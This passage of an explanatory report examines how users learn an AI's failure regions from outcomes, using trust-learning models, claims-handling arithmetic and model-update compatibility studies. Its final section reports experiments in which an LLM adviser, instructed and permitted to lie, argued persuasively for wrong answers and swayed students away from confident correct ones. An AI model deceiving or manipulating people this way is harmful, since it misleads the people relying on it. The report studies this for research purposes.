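A participant who knew the relation exactly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In the overconfident group, this meant saying "right" only when the score was above about 75%. In the underconfident group, the best cut-off was about 25%. With the reversed relation, it meant saying "right" when the score was *below* 50%.

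In the first three groups, participants learned to tell most of the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. With the standard relation, their hit rate rose from 72% to 90% and their false alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%, which raised d′ from about 0.6 to 2.2. Participants with the overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers right at first and 19% by the end. They didn't need accurate confidence scores to learn when to trust the AI, as long as higher scores still went with more right answers.

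The reversed group began below chance because people trusted high scores, which for this group usually came with wrong answers. By the end they averaged 69%, but probably few of them scored near that average. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no higher than 60%. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. If the non-learners were guessing, the rest must have averaged about 84%, nearly as high as the groups with more natural relations.

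The 60% cut-off misclassifies some people. Someone who guesses on all 20 trials has a 13% chance of scoring above it, and someone who is right 70% of the time has a 23% chance of failing to. Still, chance alone can't explain such a large difference between groups. The reversed relation was hard because people had to give up a reasonable belief and then adopt its opposite. By the end, the non-learners seem to have stopped treating a high score as a good sign without starting to treat it as a bad one, so the scores no longer helped them.

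### How one error affects trust in other cases

To describe this learning trial by trial, Li and Steyvers used a model with two quantities that change after each outcome. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and 10% has −2.20. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the accuracy the user expects at that confidence, then

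log-odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log-odds of *c*

The *baseline*, *b*, is how much the user trusts the AI regardless of the score. The *sensitivity*, *w*, is how much the score affects the user's trust. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Someone who ignores them has *w* = 0, and someone who trusts the AI less when the score is higher has a negative *w*.

After each outcome, the user compares it with what they expected. The prediction error is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and 0 − *v* if it was wrong. The user then corrects both quantities:

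new *b* = *b* + (learning rate for *b*) × prediction error

new *w* = *w* + (learning rate for *w*) × prediction error × log-odds of *c*

This is a version of the *Rescorla–Wagner rule*, which psychologists first used to describe conditioning. Li and Steyvers fitted separate learning rates for trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong. On average, participants started with *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.69, so they expected an AI showing 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. People may well start from different baselines. In Biswas and colleagues' three-task experiment, first estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

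Suppose that a user with these average starting values sees the AI give an answer with 90% confidence, and the answer is wrong. In the overconfident group, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. The steps are:

1. The log-odds of the user's belief are 0.6 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a probability of 0.89.
2. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.
3. The new baseline is 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
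4. The new sensitivity is 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.
5. The log-odds of the new belief at 90% confidence are 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, which is a probability of 0.82.

The error also lowers the user's belief that answers given with 50% confidence are right, from 0.65 to 0.55, even though those cases are quite unlike the one that went wrong. This belief depends only on *b*, since the log-odds of 50% are zero. The drop is larger in percentage points than the one at 90%.

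Participants rarely saw an error like the one in this example. In the overconfident group, wrong answers mostly came with confidence scores between 40% and 60%, and hardly ever with 90%. After a more typical error, made at 50% confidence, the model predicts that trust falls from 0.65 to 0.58 for answers at 50% and from 0.89 to 0.86 for answers at 90%. The loss of trust still spreads to other cases, but it is smaller than in the example.

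The same arithmetic can describe a claims handler if we replace the log-odds of confidence with +1 for a printed claim and −1 for a handwritten one. Suppose the handler starts out expecting 90% accuracy on both kinds, and the AI then makes an error on a handwritten claim. With learning rates of 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, the handler's expected accuracy drops to 85% for handwritten claims and 86% for printed ones. If both rates were 0.25, it would still drop to 85% for handwritten claims but stay at 90% for printed ones. To learn where the AI fails, the handler has to put much of the correction into *w*, which represents the difference between the two kinds of claim. A handler who mainly corrects the baseline, *b*, learns mostly that the AI is less reliable than it seemed, much like one who keeps a single tally for all claims.

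The average participant in the overconfident group learned the difference. Their baseline fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and their sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. At the starting values, they were more likely to say "right" than "wrong" for any score above about 25%. At the final values, they did so only for scores above about 66%. They were still somewhat too trusting, because the best cut-off was 75%.

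Li and Steyvers found that the learning rates depended on the kind of outcome. With the overconfident AI, participants changed their baseline more after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29), but changed their sensitivity much more after right answers (0.55 against 0.05). The underconfident group showed the opposite pattern. Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative outcomes. That may be too generous, because participants couldn't know at the start which outcomes would be informative, and the model uses the same rates from the first trial to the last. Also, most of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in this experiment came with scores near 50%, where an error can hardly change *w* whatever the learning rate, so that rate is hard to estimate from the data.

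In the reversed group, the rate for sensitivity after a wrong answer was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners, while their rates for the baseline were similar. Learners and non-learners therefore differed in how they interpreted the scores rather than in how readily they lost trust in the AI. The rates don't explain why only some people revised their interpretation, because the researchers calculated the rates from the same answers they had used to sort people into learners and non-learners.

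The model predicted 75% of individual judgements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It assumes that someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will answer "right" 80% of the time. But answering "right" every time would have earned that person the most. If some participants did this, the model would overstate how strongly the scores affected their beliefs, and part of the rise in sensitivity would come from answering more consistently.

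Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, new outcomes change a user's belief less and less as past cases accumulate in the tally. The Rescorla–Wagner rule with constant learning rates always gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones, so the belief never settles. The first error in the worked example has about the same effect at 90% confidence as it would on a tally with a prior strength of 11. After 100 more outcomes, an error would barely move the tally, but it would affect a Rescorla–Wagner user with the same expectation as much as before. Fifty trials are too few to show which rule better describes someone who has used a system for a year.

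### What these experiments leave out

Li and Steyvers's participants did everything in one session of about nine minutes, including the instructions. Li and Steyvers did not test whether participants remembered the pattern the next day or could apply it to another task, and they list this as a limitation. They also expect learning to be harder when outcomes come late or not at all.

The participants also saw far more errors than most users do. The AI was wrong on about 25 of the 50 trials. At the insurer, a handler would need to see the outcomes of more than 600 claims to see 25 errors. Participants also didn't have to work out which feature mattered, because the confidence score was the only useful information on the screen. The assembly-line workers had to find the relevant features themselves, but they had only a few to choose from. A claim has dozens of features, including some that nobody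 has recorded.

In both experiments, the researchers made sure that users couldn't judge the cases themselves. The results therefore show that people can learn about an AI's errors from outcomes alone, but the design leaves out much of what happens at work. An experienced claims handler may spot a wrong recommendation before any outcome arrives, and so learn faster. The same handler may also wrongly reject a good recommendation and count it as an AI failure.

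In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) asked 288 participants, who could judge the cases themselves, to predict house prices with the help of AI models. They distinguished between learning *from* an AI, which improves people's own predictions, and learning *about* it, which improves how much weight they give its advice. Showing participants how the AI made its predictions helped them learn from it, especially when the rule was simple. Participants with a more complex or entirely hidden rule learned more about the AI, in the sense that they were less likely to discount good advice.

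Weaker predictors did best when they could see a moderately complex rule, and stronger predictors did best when the rule was hidden. Skilled users' main problem was ignoring advice that would have helped. These results concern how much weight the AI's advice deserves in general, and participants could get better at judging that without knowing which houses the AI priced badly. Jiang and colleagues' distinction also makes any learning curve from real work harder to interpret, since users' final decisions can become more accurate because they have learned the job.

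### Longer use

Studies that follow people for longer mostly agree that trust and reliance respond to how well the AI performs. Kahr and colleagues have done several, including *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), in which participants estimated jail sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate AI more, and their trust ratings of it rose over the cases. Their willingness to follow advice did not decline. Twenty cases is hardly long-term use, but the results fit the shorter experiments, in which people also adjusted to what they saw.

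Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, during which the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, trust and reliance changed differently over time. Some early experiences led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance had changed. Neither the tally nor constant learning rates fit this pattern, because neither gives early outcomes extra weight.

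Participants also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with the AI. They may have been keeping a running tally of its right and wrong recommendations, so that one more error mattered less after many cases, or they may equally have stopped looking closely. A curve of overall trust can't distinguish between these explanations, and Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

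Longer experience may also change users' own judgement. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes research on credit ratings in which participants first gave their own rating, then saw the AI's advice and could revise it. They also got feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. At first they treated the AI as a second opinion and changed their ratings only slightly. Over the sessions their accuracy rose, they relied more on the advice, and their first guesses moved closer to the AI's predictions. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, they were learning from the AI as well as about it. Users who learn to judge cases as the AI does may also pick up its mistakes. They would then be less likely to notice a wrong recommendation by comparing it with their own first answer.

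Users may also accept more of an AI's recommendations because they lose confidence in their own judgement, as the results of Biswas and colleagues suggest. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined how people's confidence in an AI and in themselves changes, and how it affects whether they take the AI's advice.

The users with the longest experience were interviewed for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), in which Kahr and colleagues spoke to logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts could clearly describe its imperfections but had still come to trust it. Users should reach roughly this state, with a good opinion of the system overall and a list of cases to check. But the interviews don't show how accurate the experts' lists were or how many outcomes they had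 needed to see, and the experts had not received feedback on every plan, as participants in an experiment do.

These studies support the general direction of the short learning curves but can't confirm their shape, because they measure trust, reliance or the accuracy of final decisions. None plots how well users know a failure region from one session to the next. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure reliance and calibration straight after people use an AI, and that even studies of repeated use don't test whether people keep their ability to reason without it. A handler who loses that ability may remember that handwritten claims need checking but no longer be able to check them well.

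To protect their colleagues' well-being, the logistics experts sometimes overrode plans they knew were correct, so a log of their decisions would be a poor measure of what they knew.

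## How many outcomes it takes, and what a model update undoes

AI errors are usually much rarer at work than in these experiments, and a user may handle dozens of cases before seeing the first error of a particular kind. The number of outcomes a user needs to see to learn where the AI fails depends on how common that type of case is, how often the AI fails on it, and how firmly the user already believes that the AI is reliable. If the developer then replaces the model, much of what the user has learned can become wrong.

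### The wait for a first failure

The insurer's AI is wrong on 40% of handwritten claims, and 5% of all claims are handwritten, so 2% of all claims are failures on handwritten ones. If *q* is this share, the chance that a handler has seen no such failure after *n* claims is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* = 0.02, the chance of having seen no failures is 36% after 50 claims and 5% after 150. A typical handler sees the first failure at the 35th claim. A user needs about 3/*q* cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If only 1% of claims were handwritten, *q* would be 0.004, and a handler would need about 750 claims for the same chance.

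One failure is rarely enough to change a sensible handler's decisions. Take a handler who starts with a prior of 0.90 and a prior strength of 10, keeps a separate tally for handwritten claims, and sees every outcome. After 100 claims, this handler will on average have seen five handwritten ones, including two failures. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, their belief about handwritten claims is then (9 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.80, which is exactly the break-even accuracy. In general, the number of cases from inside the region that brings the average user to this point is

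S × (prior − break-even accuracy) / (break-even accuracy − AI's accuracy in the region).

For this handler, it is 10 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 5 handwritten claims. With a prior strength of 50, it would be 25 handwritten claims, or 500 claims in all.

Luck makes a large difference between individuals. After 100 claims, only about half of such handlers would hold a belief of 80% or lower. After 300 claims, about 85% of handlers would. A handler who keeps one tally for all claims never reaches a belief that low, because that tally rises towards 96%.

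As the AI improves, users take longer to learn where it fails. In the table, handwritten claims stay at 5% of the total, but the AI gets better at reading them.

| AI's accuracy on handwritten claims | Claims needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure on one | Claims needed for average belief to reach 80% | Loss per 1,000 claims from accepting the handwritten ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 149 | 100 | 200 cents |
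| 70% | 199 | 200 | 100 cents |
| 75% | 239 | 400 | 50 cents |
| 78% | 271 | 1,000 | 20 cents |

As the AI's accuracy approaches the break-even point, a handler needs more outcomes to learn that the accuracy is still below that point, but loses less on each handwritten claim they wrongly trust in the meantime. In every row, the average handler loses 20 cents before their belief reaches 80%. The loss also stays the same if handwritten claims become rarer, because the handler still needs five of them to learn. So a longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss. A stronger prior does increase the loss, which would be 100 cents in every row with a prior strength of 50.

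Whether the user gets enough outcomes depends on how often they use the system. A handler who processes 40 claims a day sees 100 in less than three days. A doctor who uses an AI for two patients a week needs about a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

### Telling a failure region from a coincidence

These figures apply to a handler who already sorts claims by handwriting. A handler who doesn't must first notice what the errors have in common, and the first few errors can share features by chance. After 100 claims the AI has made about four errors, two on handwritten claims and two on printed ones. Suppose that claims also have 40 other features, each found independently in 5% of claims, and that none of them affects the AI. There is a 43% chance that at least one of these features appears in two or more of the four errors. A handler who looks for a pattern at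 this stage could easily blame a particular clinic or kind of injury.

After 200 claims there are about eight errors, and about four of them involve handwriting. The chance that at least one of the 40 irrelevant features appears in four or more of the eight is only 1.5%. Doubling the number of outcomes therefore removes most of the false leads, but only if the handler remembers all eight errors and what those claims looked like. Features found in half of all claims would produce more coincidences, so a handler would need more errors to rule them out.

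### Learning about rare events from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of how people judge rare events that they know only from experience. In the study, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

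In one pair, students chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, otherwise nothing. Of the students who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had tried the buttons. Across all six pairs, students who had tried the buttons chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted, while those who had read the description mostly chose as if rare outcomes mattered more.

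Hertwig and colleagues give two explanations. One is that people look at few outcomes. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per pair, and on average 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. Small samples make this more likely than the reverse. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a rare outcome, about 392 will see it once or never, 285 will see it the expected two times, and 323 will see it more often. The other explanation is that recent outcomes count for more, and a rare outcome is unlikely to be among them. The second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

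Other researchers disputed how much of this was psychological. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the whole difference came from sampling error, since people who have hardly seen the rare outcome can't be expected to give it full weight (cited in Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*). *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets with about 45,000 choices from experience. When people decided when to stop looking, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap between experience and description, but some of the gap remained in trials where people had seen outcomes at close to their true rates. The evidence that people give recent outcomes more weight was weaker. Of 21 studies,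 ten found that they did, nine found no difference, and two found that early outcomes counted for more.

The gap was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, and much smaller when both were risky. Accepting or overriding a recommendation in the claims example is the first kind of choice, because overriding always pays 0. For a handler who thinks of all claims as one group, errors are rare, with a probability of 3.9%. If a wrongly accepted claim cost 120 cents instead of 16, accepting everything would lose an average of 0.8 cents per claim. But after 17 claims, about half of all handlers would have seen no errors, so accepting would look steadily profitable to them.

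Once a handler has learned to treat handwritten claims separately, failures are no longer rare, because the AI fails on 40% of those claims. Underweighting rare events is therefore mainly a problem before the user finds the failure region. Underweighting caused by small samples should also shrink as the user sees more outcomes, but any caused by recency would persist.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the difference between learning about a risk from experience and reading a description of it may explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. Parents read that a side effect occurs in one child in 14,000, while few doctors have ever seen a case. A manager who has read the AI's error statistics and a handler who has used it for a month could disagree for the same reason.

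### How people generalise from one answer to others

After seeing an error, a user has to decide which other cases it is evidence about. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this with large language models (LLMs). Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, with questions from 79 tasks used to test LLMs on subjects from mathematics to law.

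For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used an algorithm to pick pairs more likely to change it. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their beliefs. For random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Perceived difficulty seemed to matter too. A correct LLM answer to a simple question about colour had a small predicted effect on beliefs about a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer had a larger one.

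People might judge each other this way, but it works badly when different things are hard for the AI. In one example, an LLM correctly kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on another problem with almost the same wording. Seeing the first answer made people more confident that the second would be right. At the insurer, a handler who sees the AI misread a neatly written date may conclude that it can't read a complicated printed invoice, although it may read the invoice perfectly.

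Vafa and colleagues then compared eight LLMs, estimating how well people's predicted beliefs about each model would match its answers. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569 out of 1) for a user who relies on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but lowest (0.379) for a user who requires 99% confidence. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. However, scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. They depend almost entirely on questions that the LLMs got wrong, and they imply that people would give every LLM around a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the larger models were worse, but the results suggest that people couldn't tell where any of the eight would fail.

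Those LLMs are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The judgements about pairs of questions are less dated, because participants didn't know which LLM they were judging. But each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate, so the study doesn't show how people combine many outcomes, as users of a system have to.

Other research also finds that people treat AI abilities as more uniform or more human than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that the same things would be hard for an LLM as for a person. People can also generalise from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite work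 by Richardson and others in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

A little generalisation in the wrong direction can hide a failure region permanently. Suppose the handler treats each outcome on a printed claim as worth one-tenth of an outcome on a handwritten one. Every 100 claims then add the following to the handwritten tally:

- from five handwritten claims, 3 successes and 2 failures
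- from 95 printed claims, 9.31 successes and 0.19 failures

Together these make 12.31 successes out of 14.5, so the belief settles near 85%, and the handler keeps accepting handwritten claims however long they work with the AI. Any weight above about 6% keeps the belief over 80%. Giving wrong answers somewhat more weight than right ones, as Vafa and colleagues' figures suggest people do, would hardly lower the belief, because the AI makes so few errors on printed claims. A user can correctly identify where the AI fails and still overestimate its accuracy there if successes elsewhere keep influencing their belief.

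### Compatibility between an old model and a new one

These calculations assume the AI stays the same. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when a developer replaces it with a more accurate version. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

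To measure this problem, they define the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old model's right answers that stay right:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

An update that introduces no new errors has a compatibility of 100%. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 94% and has a compatibility of 95%. Out of 1,000 cases, the old model was right on 900. The new model is right on 95% of those, or 855, and makes new errors on the other 45. It also fixes 85 of the 100 old errors.

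With the payoffs of the claims example, a user who knew exactly where the old model failed accepted 90 right answers and overrode ten wrong ones before the update, earning 90 × 4 = 360 cents. If they keep the same habits after the update, an average of 4.5 of the 90 answers they accept are wrong, and they earn 85.5 × 4 − 4.5 × 16 = 270 cents.

| Earnings per 100 cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
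| User who accepts everything | 200 cents | 280 cents |
| User who overrides the old model's failures | 360 cents | 270 cents |
| User who knows the current model's failures | 360 cents | 376 cents |

The update harms a user who had learned the system's failures perfectly, and that user now earns slightly less than someone who accepts every recommendation. It helps a user who had never learned any of the failures.

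A compatibility of 95% is only slightly higher than chance would produce. If the new model's errors were unrelated to the old one's, the new model would be right on 94% of any group of cases, including those the old model got right, so compatibility would be 94%. The update would then introduce 5.4 new errors in 100 cases, compared with 4.5 at a compatibility of 95%. With these two accuracies, compatibility can't be lower than 93.3%, because the new model makes only six errors in 100 cases.

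The score also gives equal weight to every new error, although some do no harm to a particular user. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if the new version is right on every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. A handler who already overrides the AI on all handwritten claims isn't harmed when a new version makes different errors on them. The general score leaves out each user's mental model because developers usually can't observe it.

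### The update experiments

The researchers used the assembly-line game to test whether incompatible updates harm real users. Workers played 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75. The description of the failure region stayed the same for some workers and changed from two features to three for others. In the second case, the update was either compatible, making the region smaller (for example, from blue squares to small blue squares), or incompatible, introducing errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

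Workers earned more after a compatible update than workers whose AI hadn't changed. After an incompatible update they earned less, even though the AI, Marvin, was now more accurate. Their earnings dropped at first and then levelled off as they learned the new region where it failed.

The payoffs explain why the drop can be large. A worker who knew the original region would earn 320 cents per 100 objects. After a compatible update, the same rule would still earn 320 cents, and a worker who learned the new region could earn 340. If an incompatible update moved all of Marvin's errors outside the old region, the old rule would earn 20 cents. The region after the incompatible update was also harder to describe than the original, which may account for some of the lasting loss compared with no update. But the region after the compatible update also had three features, and workers did better with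 it.

The experiment used invented updates, so Bansal and colleagues also measured the compatibility of real ones, meaning the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also got right. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were better at ranking cases by risk, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Many updates to a working system are smaller changes than going from 200 to 5,000 examples, and may be more compatible. Still, ordinary training doesn't use the previous version, so nothing in it favours keeping the old answers right.

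Developers can change this. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers. The researchers added a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

A higher λ gives more weight to avoiding new errors. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting updates to individual users. In one set of results, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 60% for one user but only 4% for others.

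### Why experienced users may relearn slowly

A user with long experience of the old model can take longer than a newcomer to discover a new failure region. Suppose a handler has seen the outcomes of 1,000 claims, including 50 with photographs, and the AI was right on 49 of those. With the same prior as before, the handler's estimate of the AI's accuracy on claims with photographs is (9 + 49) / (10 + 50), or about 97%, based on the equivalent of 60 cases. Then an update reduces the AI's accuracy on claims with photographs to 60%.

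If the handler keeps adding to the old tally, the belief will fall to 80% after another 50 claims with photographs. Claims with photographs make up 5% of all claims, so the handler has to process another 1,000 claims and loses 200 cents doing so. A newcomer would need 100 claims and lose 20 cents. The old outcomes wouldn't slow down someone who learns at a constant rate, as in Li and Steyvers's model.

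A handler who knows about the update could start the tally again, but this would throw away everything they had learned, including what is still true. A compromise is to keep the old belief of 97% but reduce its weight to ten cases. The average handler would then reach 80% after about 170 claims. Reducing the weight requires knowing that the model has changed, which the recommendations may not make obvious.

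## What users learn when no outcome is shown

In the example so far, the claims handler has found out after every claim whether the AI was right, but many users never find out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event or a family argument rarely learns whether the answer was right, and in other settings outcomes arrive late or only for some cases. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, a user who sees no outcomes keeps the same estimate of the AI's accuracy they started with. People could still learn something by comparing the AI's answers with their own, or by noticing answers that make no sense. Some older experiments found that people do learn without seeing outcomes, but the most recent ones found almost no learning.

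### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people stop following an AI that keeps giving wrong answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. For example, they had to decide whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it goes down).

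The students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was an LLM. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. After each one, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions the student had confidently got right and two the student had confidently got wrong. The LLM argued for the student's answer on two of them and against it on the other two. Depending on the group, it was right on all four, on two or on none. The fifth question was one the student had answered with little confidence. The LLM always argued against that answer, so it was right for about half of the students. The main measure was how often it persuaded the student on this question.

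The second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody saw the correct answers.

| LLM's record in the first four conversations | Students won over on the fifth, with feedback | Students won over on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 95% | 90% |
| Right twice | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With groups of this size, a difference of roughly 13 points in either direction could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the gap between the best and worst records with feedback. That gap is too large to be chance, although the middle group doesn't differ reliably from either the best or the worst.

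Jones and colleagues call the students' adjustment far from perfect, because the LLM that was never right still persuaded 61% of them. They estimate that about 40% of students this unsure would have switched answers by chance. But four errors shouldn't necessarily destroy a user's trust. A student who starts out expecting 80% accuracy, with a prior worth 10 observations, would still expect 8/14, or 57%, after four failures. The students' average confidence in their own answer was 21%. If 0% meant a coin toss and 100% meant certainty, that is about a 60% chance of being right. Such a student has little reason to prefer either answer, so a good argument could easily sway them.

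The conversations made students feel better informed. Across the three groups with feedback, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### When students were sure of their answer

In the third experiment, the LLM argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question. The researchers chose the question that each student had got right with the most confidence, 95% on average, because an answer that someone barely believes is easy to change. They randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, which removes the concern that the first two experiments had recruited different kinds of student. They also assigned half of the students to receive hints instead of conversations. Each hint was a single message that named the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons.

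| | LLM right four times before | LLM wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The pattern was the same as before. Students who saw the correct answers were far more likely to follow the LLM with the good record. Those who didn't see them followed the LLM with the bad record slightly more often, though that difference could easily be chance. Given the size of the groups, a good record might have added about 10 points without feedback, compared with 46 points with feedback.

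Hints changed fewer minds than conversations did, but the source's track record still had an effect when students saw the correct answers. So people can learn from outcomes whether a source is good without having a conversation with it. Jones and colleagues think students may have learned how reliable the LLM's answers were, and that its arguments added a separate, roughly constant amount of persuasion.

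People who learn how reliable an AI is, but not where it fails, can follow it even when they already have the right answer. After seeing the LLM be right four times out of four, 67% of these students followed it to a wrong answer on a question they had got right with near certainty. They had no way to predict this failure, because all four experiments varied the LLM's overall reliability and its errors didn't depend on the kind of question. The experiments therefore can't show whether students would notice, without feedback, if an LLM was good at physics but bad at probability.

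Students did resist some errors as they happened. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the LLM disagreed with the student, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if its answer was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. With hints the figures were 25% and 32%, so the arguments seem to have helped students recognize false answers. Yet students who had heard four false answers were no harder to persuade on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Students may also have remembered the errors as belonging to particular questions. That would be a first step towards learning where the AI fails, but a fifth question on an unrelated subject can't show whether it happened.

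### Where trust starts

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is then lost. In the first experiment, one LLM was right half the time, and the share of disagreeing students it persuaded fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. For the LLM that was never right, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, none of the three groups showed a steady change.

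This conclusion fits the questions on which students were unsure, where success was already near 90% and could hardly rise. It fits the third experiment less well. When the LLM had a perfect record, 67% of students who had seen that record confirmed gave up a confident answer for the LLM's, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Seeing the LLM's successes seems to have made students more willing to switch. The feedback also showed these students that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, so self-doubt may explain some of the increase. Students with the unreliable LLM received the same feedback about their own answers, so self-doubt can't explain the gap between 67% and 21%.

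In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either an LLM or another participant, and the person taking the advice always saw the correct answers afterwards. The researchers told both kinds of adviser which answer to argue for. Over the five conversations, LLMs succeeded 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. LLMs already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

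On the last question, an LLM that had been right four times persuaded 90% of the people it advised, compared with 55% for an LLM that had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both kinds of adviser were shown to be right equally often, so people weren't just counting successes. The human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. One explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". People who hear a right answer with a silly reason may put it down to luck. They may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Users seem quick to judge an AI's future answers by its past ones, if they find out whether those were right.

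### Agreement in place of outcomes

Without outcomes, the obvious standard is one's own opinion. A handler who decides a claim before looking at the recommendation can count how often the two match. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show what that count is worth. Let *a* be the user's accuracy and *p* the AI's. If there are two possible answers and the user's errors are unrelated to the AI's, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

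agreement rate = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

The agreement rate rises with the AI's accuracy as long as the user is right more than half the time, so users can learn from it. But a user who treats it as the AI's accuracy will underestimate any AI that is right more than half the time, unless the user never makes mistakes. A handler who is right on 80% of claims would agree with the insurer's AI on only 78%, although the AI is right on 96.1%. If the handler took 78% as the AI's accuracy, they would place the AI below the break-even accuracy.

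Agreement with an AI is more informative when the user is confident. If the AI contradicts an answer the user is certain of, the user can be equally certain that the AI is wrong, but the contradiction means little if the user was only guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung call weighting agreement by one's own confidence the *agreement-in-confidence heuristic*. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%. A user who is right on 71% of cases agrees with them 62% and 54% of the time, and these rates are hard to tell apart. On cases where the same user is right 90% of the time, the rates are 74% and 58%, which are easier to distinguish.

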